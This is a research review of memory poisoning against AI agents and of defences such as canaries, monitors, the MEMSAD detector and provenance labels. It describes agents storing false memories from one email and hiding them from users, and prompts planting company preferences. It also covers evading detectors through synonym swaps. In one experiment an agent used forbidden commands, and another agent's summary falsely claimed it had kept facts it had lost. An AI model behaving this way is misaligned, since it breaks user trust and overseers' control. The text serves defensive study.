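No published experiment appears to have planted canaries in an agent's memory and measured how many attacks they expose. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that attacks agents and scores their behaviour, but despite its name it plants no canaries. The available evidence comes from one study that planted facts but ran no attacks, and from several that attacked memories containing no canaries.

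### How often memory poisoning works

*MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of ten agents, measured how much a poisoned memory changes their behaviour. With clean memories, the agents completed 91 to 97 percent of tasks correctly. With poisoned ones, 55 to 67 percent of their responses moved towards the attacker's target. Poison that arrived through a tool or another agent did more damage than poison a user typed in. Cleaning the memory reduced the average share of affected responses to 27 percent, but worked much better at the first of three difficulty levels (8 percent) than at the third (37 percent).

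A single email may be enough for an attacker to plant a false memory in an AI agent. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent one malicious message to agents that manage a user's inbox. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, didn't tell the user and acted on it in a later session. Attacks succeeded in 49 of 56 cases with an agent running on GPT-5.4 and in 40 of 56 with another running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

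Legitimate memories can make memory poisoning less likely to succeed. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions about hospital patients and shares one memory among all the staff. The attacker, an ordinary user, tries to make the agent remember that one patient's records are now under another patient's number. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62 percent of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53 percent on a small Llama model. When it already held six legitimate memories, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to 7 percent and zero.

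The false note had less effect on the two models for different reasons. The agent retrieves only three memories per question, and with GPT-4o-mini these were often legitimate ones, so the false note reached the model about a quarter as often as before. The Llama model nearly always received the false note but followed the correct examples. These are old, small models, and Sunil and colleagues tested a single pair of patients. Their agent also compared texts letter by letter, whereas most memory systems compare meanings.

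An attack designed for a full memory is much less affected. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an attack study that shares its title with the benchmark, tested a poisoned entry triggered by a particular phrase. When the phrase appeared, the agent retrieved the entry more than 95 percent of the time, whether it had 1,000 or 7,000 harmless memories. The attack as a whole succeeded up to 95 percent of the time. Memory software that extracts and rewrites facts is a problem for canaries, but the rewriting also made older, cruder attacks far less successful. One succeeded 72 percent of the time when the system stored text unchanged, but only 2 percent of the time with Mem0, a widely used memory system.

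Even an attack that rarely works can succeed eventually, because the poisoned entry stays in memory. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) tested an attack whose poisoned entries were retrieved for 14 percent of the targeted questions. If questions were independent, the chance of retrieving a poisoned entry at least once in 16 such questions would be 1 − 0.86¹⁶, or about 91 percent.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

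The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers described "AI recommendation poisoning" in February. They reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant something in an AI assistant's memory. The links were typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

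All 31 were real businesses, including a security vendor. Free software makes such buttons easy to add to a website. But Microsoft counted attempts to alter memories, not successful alterations, and its post gives no figure for how many people clicked. The effect of the attempts varied between assistants and over time, and several previously reported tricks no longer worked on Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot.

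Microsoft advises security teams to look for these attempts by searching emails, chat messages and records of clicks for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". This should work well against the current campaigns, which all used such phrases. An attacker can avoid detection by choosing other words or by putting the instruction on the web page instead of in the link.

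A canary elsewhere in the memory would probably miss these attempts, because the prompt adds a preference and leaves other entries alone. A more promising test is to ask the assistant the same question with its memory on and off. If it recommends a certain cloud provider first only when the memory is on, a stored entry is probably responsible. The tester would have to repeat the question, because answers vary. The tester would then have to read the entry, since the user may have actually said she likes that provider.

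### When a planted fact goes missing

The obvious way to use a planted fact is to check whether it's still there. *Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) measured how long such facts last when nobody is attacking. A coding agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to audit 64 files in one long conversation. Each time the conversation filled the available space, the software compressed it into a summary, and the agent continued from that summary.

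The agent first read a file of ten invented facts, including a build-freeze code and a rollback deadline. The experimenter then deleted the file. In one run, the facts existed only in the conversation. In the other, a separate store also held them and reinserted them into the conversation after every compression.

| | Conversation only | With a separate store |
|---|---|---|
| Compressions | 108 | 138 |
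| Summaries with all ten facts | 2 | 53 |
| Summaries with some of the facts | 0 | 0 |
| Summaries with none of the facts | 106 | 85 |
| Deliveries of all ten facts by the store | none | 139 |

Without the store, the facts disappeared at the first compression. They came back for two summaries in the middle of the run, after one of the agent's searches happened to find them again. An alarm for summaries that lacked the facts would have gone off 106 times out of 108 with no attacker present. Even in the run with the store, which kept returning the facts to the conversation, they were missing from 62 percent of the summaries, including the last 72. The loss of a planted fact from a summary is therefore very weak evidence of an attack.

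The facts were also either all kept or all lost together. The sampling formula for change canaries assumes that each one has an independent chance of being in the damaged part, but here ten canaries gave no more information than one. A defender would do better to plant them in different conversations and on different subjects. Wang and colleagues note that memory software tends to keep names unchanged and reword other phrases, so a canary built around an invented name may last longer.

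Asking the agent whether it still has the facts is unreliable. In a pilot run, a summary included a claim that the agent had kept all ten facts, but none of the facts themselves. A known-answer probe would also have been misleading in the run without a store, because it would have passed even though the conversation had lost the facts. At the end of that run, the agent wrote all ten correctly in its report because it had searched the software's old session files on disk, using commands its instructions had forbidden. The tester therefore also needs to check where the answer came from.

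The separate store was much more reliable. It returned all ten facts at the start and after each of the 138 compressions. If a fact went missing from such a store, the company should investigate, though a manifest of the store would also reveal the loss.

Intact canaries in the store were also weak evidence that the rest of the agent's memory was intact. The ten planted facts kept arriving safely while the agent lost track of its task. It skipped two of the audit's 16 phases and later reported working on "Phase 52: Files 203–206", in a job with 64 files. The summaries repeated these mistakes. The canaries were poor detectors of this damage because the store protected them, but the task had no protection.

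Saha made only one run of each kind. Larger models may write better summaries. A long-term memory that merges notes topic by topic may also lose facts at a different rate from a conversation that the software compresses all at once.

A changed fact is better evidence than a missing one, because summarisers often drop details such as the hotel limit but should rarely turn 140 euros into 410. Many attacks, though, leave existing facts unchanged. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) planted false items in documents that six current models read while doing office work. A third of the items contradicted a detail the user had given, such as a supplier's bank account. Another third supplied a detail the user had never mentioned, and the rest were instructions to send copies of material to an outside address.

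Without a defence, only about 29 percent of the successful attacks across the six models contradicted something the user had stated. The other 71 percent only added new information, so a company would have missed them even if it regularly checked every detail its users had ever stated.

### When an agent reads a memory and acts on it

An access canary in memory would raise an alarm when the agent retrieves a planted entry. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 memories, its user asks 40 questions a day, and it retrieves five memories for each question. If every memory were equally likely to be retrieved, normal use would set off a given canary about once every five days. A company with 1,000 such users, each with one canary, would get about 200 false alarms a day.

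Other agents rarely read their memory. In another of Saha's tests, an agent had four useful notes in its store, a tool for reading them and instructions to use it, but it made no memory calls in 114 turns. A canary in that store would have raised no alarm, whatever happened to the memory.

A stricter alarm might go off only when the agent reads a memory and then does something risky. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tested this idea without canaries, by looking for any memory read followed by an outgoing message. In the attacks, a document plants an instruction in the agent's memory, and in a later session the agent follows it and sends information to the attacker. The monitor has access to which tools the agent called and in what order, but not to what the agent read or wrote.

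When the agent could get the attacker's address only through a logged memory read, the read came before the message in all 289 successful attacks. Leong considers this almost true by definition, since the agent had to find the address before it could use it. The figure is also less precise than it looks, because the 289 attacks came from 87 scenarios and repeating a scenario tends to give the same result. If we count scenarios instead of attacks, the results of each of the eight tests, taken alone, are consistent with a true exception rate of at least 10 percent, and in one case 35 percent.

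The pattern disappeared when the framework supplied the memory. In one comparison on GPT-4.1, the log showed a memory read before the message in all 80 successful attacks when the agent had to look up the instruction, and in none of 141 when the framework added it to the input. The zero follows from the design, because the agent made no lookup that could be logged.

A follow-up experiment by Leong kept the instruction in the agent's prompt and varied only whether the memory store also contained it. The agent retrieved the instruction in all 108 trials when it was in the store and in none of 108 when it wasn't. This showed that Leong's first explanation, that agents chose not to search their memory when the instruction was already in their prompt, was wrong. A company can remove this blind spot by making the framework record its own retrievals, which standard monitoring tools already allow.

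Better logging doesn't solve the problem of false alarms, because harmless sessions can produce the same pattern as an attack. An assistant does so when it looks up a client's address and then writes to her. In 4,160 trials with 13 models, between 25 and 58 percent of harmless sessions matched the pattern. If one session in 100 were an attack, at most 3.85 percent of the alarms would be real, and only about 1.7 percent if 58 percent of harmless sessions matched.

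Checking the recipient as well didn't make the method reliable. A rule against unfamiliar addresses flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside business contacts, and combining it with the memory pattern still flagged 45 percent. The pattern also didn't depend on whether the attack worked, since some models produced it every time even though the attack never succeeded on them.

An earlier version of the paper recommended the pattern as a first filter. In the latest version, Leong withdraws that advice and states that the pattern is not a usable detector. The paper includes a classifier with an AUROC of 0.99, but it learned to tell successful attacks from failed ones, its data contained no ordinary sessions, and a lookup table with 22 entries did just as well.

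A planted entry could be more specific than this pattern, because only one memory would set off the alarm. Suppose a company adds an invented contact to its agent's memory and owns that contact's mailbox. A message there would show that the agent, or someone who had read its memory, had used the address. This might expose an attack that makes the agent write to every contact in its memory. It wouldn't expose the attacks Leong studied, in which the poisoned memory contained the attacker's own address and the agent had no reason to use another. Some honest agents might also use the invented contact, as Ghifiardi's used a planted key.

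### When a new entry looks unusual

Since most attacks on memory add something, another approach is to examine each new entry before the agent stores it. Gowda's detector, MEMSAD, uses the fact that a poisoned entry has to resemble the user's questions, or the agent will never retrieve it. The detector compares the new entry c with each recent question q, using the same kind of vectors as the retriever:

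score(c) = ½ × (highest similarity to any q) + ½ × (average similarity to all q).

It then rejects the entry if the score is more than two standard deviations above the average for ordinary entries. For example, a false memory written to come up whenever the user asks about hotels would score high if she had asked about them recently.

An attacker who makes small changes to an entry's vector so that it looks less suspicious to the detector also makes it less similar to the questions, which lowers its rank in the search results. Gowda proves this for a detector that uses only the highest similarity, and proves a weaker version for the combined score.

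The experiments compared MEMSAD with other checks on three attacks, using a memory of 1,000 artificial entries. The table shows the share of poisoned entries each method caught.

| Method | Attacker can write to the store | Attacker asks ordinary questions | Attacker has a single interaction | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMSAD | 0% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Similarity to 16 fixed topic probes | 100% | 7% | 60% | 1% |
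| Rules that look for suspicious phrases | 60% | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Watermark on legitimate entries | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Watermark, rules and probes combined | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

MEMSAD caught every entry from the first attack after Gowda calibrated it on questions containing the attacker's trigger phrase, but a real defender would rarely know that phrase. The perfect score in the last row is for a combination that excludes MEMSAD, and the watermark alone achieved the same score.

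The defender's software adds the watermark to every legitimate entry and rejects entries without one. This method is closer to a record of origin than to a search for odd text. It fails when the agent turns a malicious email into a memory and the software marks that memory as legitimate.

An attacker who knew how MEMSAD worked could hide 80 to 100 percent of the poisoned entries by replacing four or five words in each with synonyms, without reducing how often the agent retrieved them. The proof covers small, continuous changes to a vector, but a synonym changes the words while barely moving the vector. In one attack, an extended version that also checks sequences of letters caught 40 percent of the disguised entries, while the original caught none.

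The 16 topic probes are the closest these tests come to known-answer probes. Their results ranged from 7 to 100 percent depending on the attack, roughly as expected for probes that cover a small, fixed set of subjects.

### Recording where each memory came from

Provenance tracking doesn't require judging how a memory looks. The software labels each entry with its source when the agent writes it, keeps the label when the agent rewrites the entry, and prevents untrusted memories from triggering important actions. In the backup example, the agent could still save its note about the web page, but the note alone couldn't make the agent send data anywhere.

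Motwani measured how well this works and its drawbacks. The software labeled anything the user said as trusted, and anything the agent wrote after reading an outside document in the same session as untrusted. In one set of runs, the model could see these labels but the software did not enforce them. In another, the software enforced them and asked a simulated user to confirm any important action based on an untrusted memory. Motwani tested each model on 150 planted items, and the table shows how many later caused a wrong action.

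| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Much of the difference in the first column comes from which items the models saved to memory. Llama saved every planted item, while Claude Haiku saved only 6 percent. Haiku also left out genuine information, saving only three of eight real supplier accounts.

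Enforcement still depends on the person who answers the confirmation requests. Every successful attack on Llama succeeded because the simulated user approved it. That user approved one bad request in ten. When the user approved half of them instead, the attack success rate on Llama rose to 15 percent. Real users who see many such requests may well stop reading them.

With no attacker present, the share of requests that the agents completed correctly without involving the user fell by 3 to 14 percentage points, to 86 percent for every model. The workload contained 15 genuine facts that arrived only in outside documents, such as a supplier's new bank account. The first time the agent needed one of them, someone had to confirm or supply it, which affected 15 of 105 requests. After that, the software treated the fact as the user's own statement. The number of these interruptions therefore depends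 on how many outside facts the agent relies on, not on how often it uses them.

Showing the labels without enforcing them was worse for the cautious models, which completed only 70 to 75 percent of requests unaided. When the agent merged a user's answer with an untrusted note on the same subject, the merged entry became untrusted and later expired, so the agent asked again. More than half of Gemini's exchanges with the user were about something the user had already told it. Keeping trusted and untrusted memories separate prevented this.

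Other tests suggest that strict rules can have far greater drawbacks. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, compared several defences on four models, including the strict method from *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*. Their own system grades what each source is allowed to establish. If a web page states that the company has approved a supplier, the agent may report that statement but may not treat it as permission to pay.

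| Defence | Successful attacks | Memories recalled after a user asked the agent to keep them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11–50% | 72–80% |
| Strict method | 0.5–2.7% | 2–10% |
| SAFE-Mem | 1.5–6.2% | 83–86% |

The strict method looks almost unusable here, but Motwani notes that its own evaluation found no loss of usefulness when users could confirm an outside fact once. This test had no such step, which may explain much of the gap. SAFE-Mem is weaker when a document merely suggests something about the user. The agent avoided asserting the suggestion in only about half of these cases, compared with roughly 95 percent or more under the strict method.

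Provenance labels also help repair an agent's memory, which a canary can't do. When Motwani withdrew the malicious documents at the end of each run, the software could find and remove every planted item that carried a label. Without labels, 67 to 93 percent of the saved items stayed in memory, because nothing connected the agent's notes to their source documents. The labels covered whole sessions, so the removal probably deleted some genuine memories too, but Motwani didn't measure how many.

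The attack texts in these experiments were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so determined attackers may do better. Even so, there is direct evidence that provenance works against memory poisoning and none that planted canaries do, so a company choosing between them should start with provenance.

Provenance doesn't help when a trusted memory becomes wrong by accident. In the peanut example, the user did mention his sister's possible allergy, so every version of the note would have carried a trusted label, including the one that turned a guess into a fact. Asking the agent from time to time whether anyone has confirmed the allergy would be more likely to reveal the mistake.
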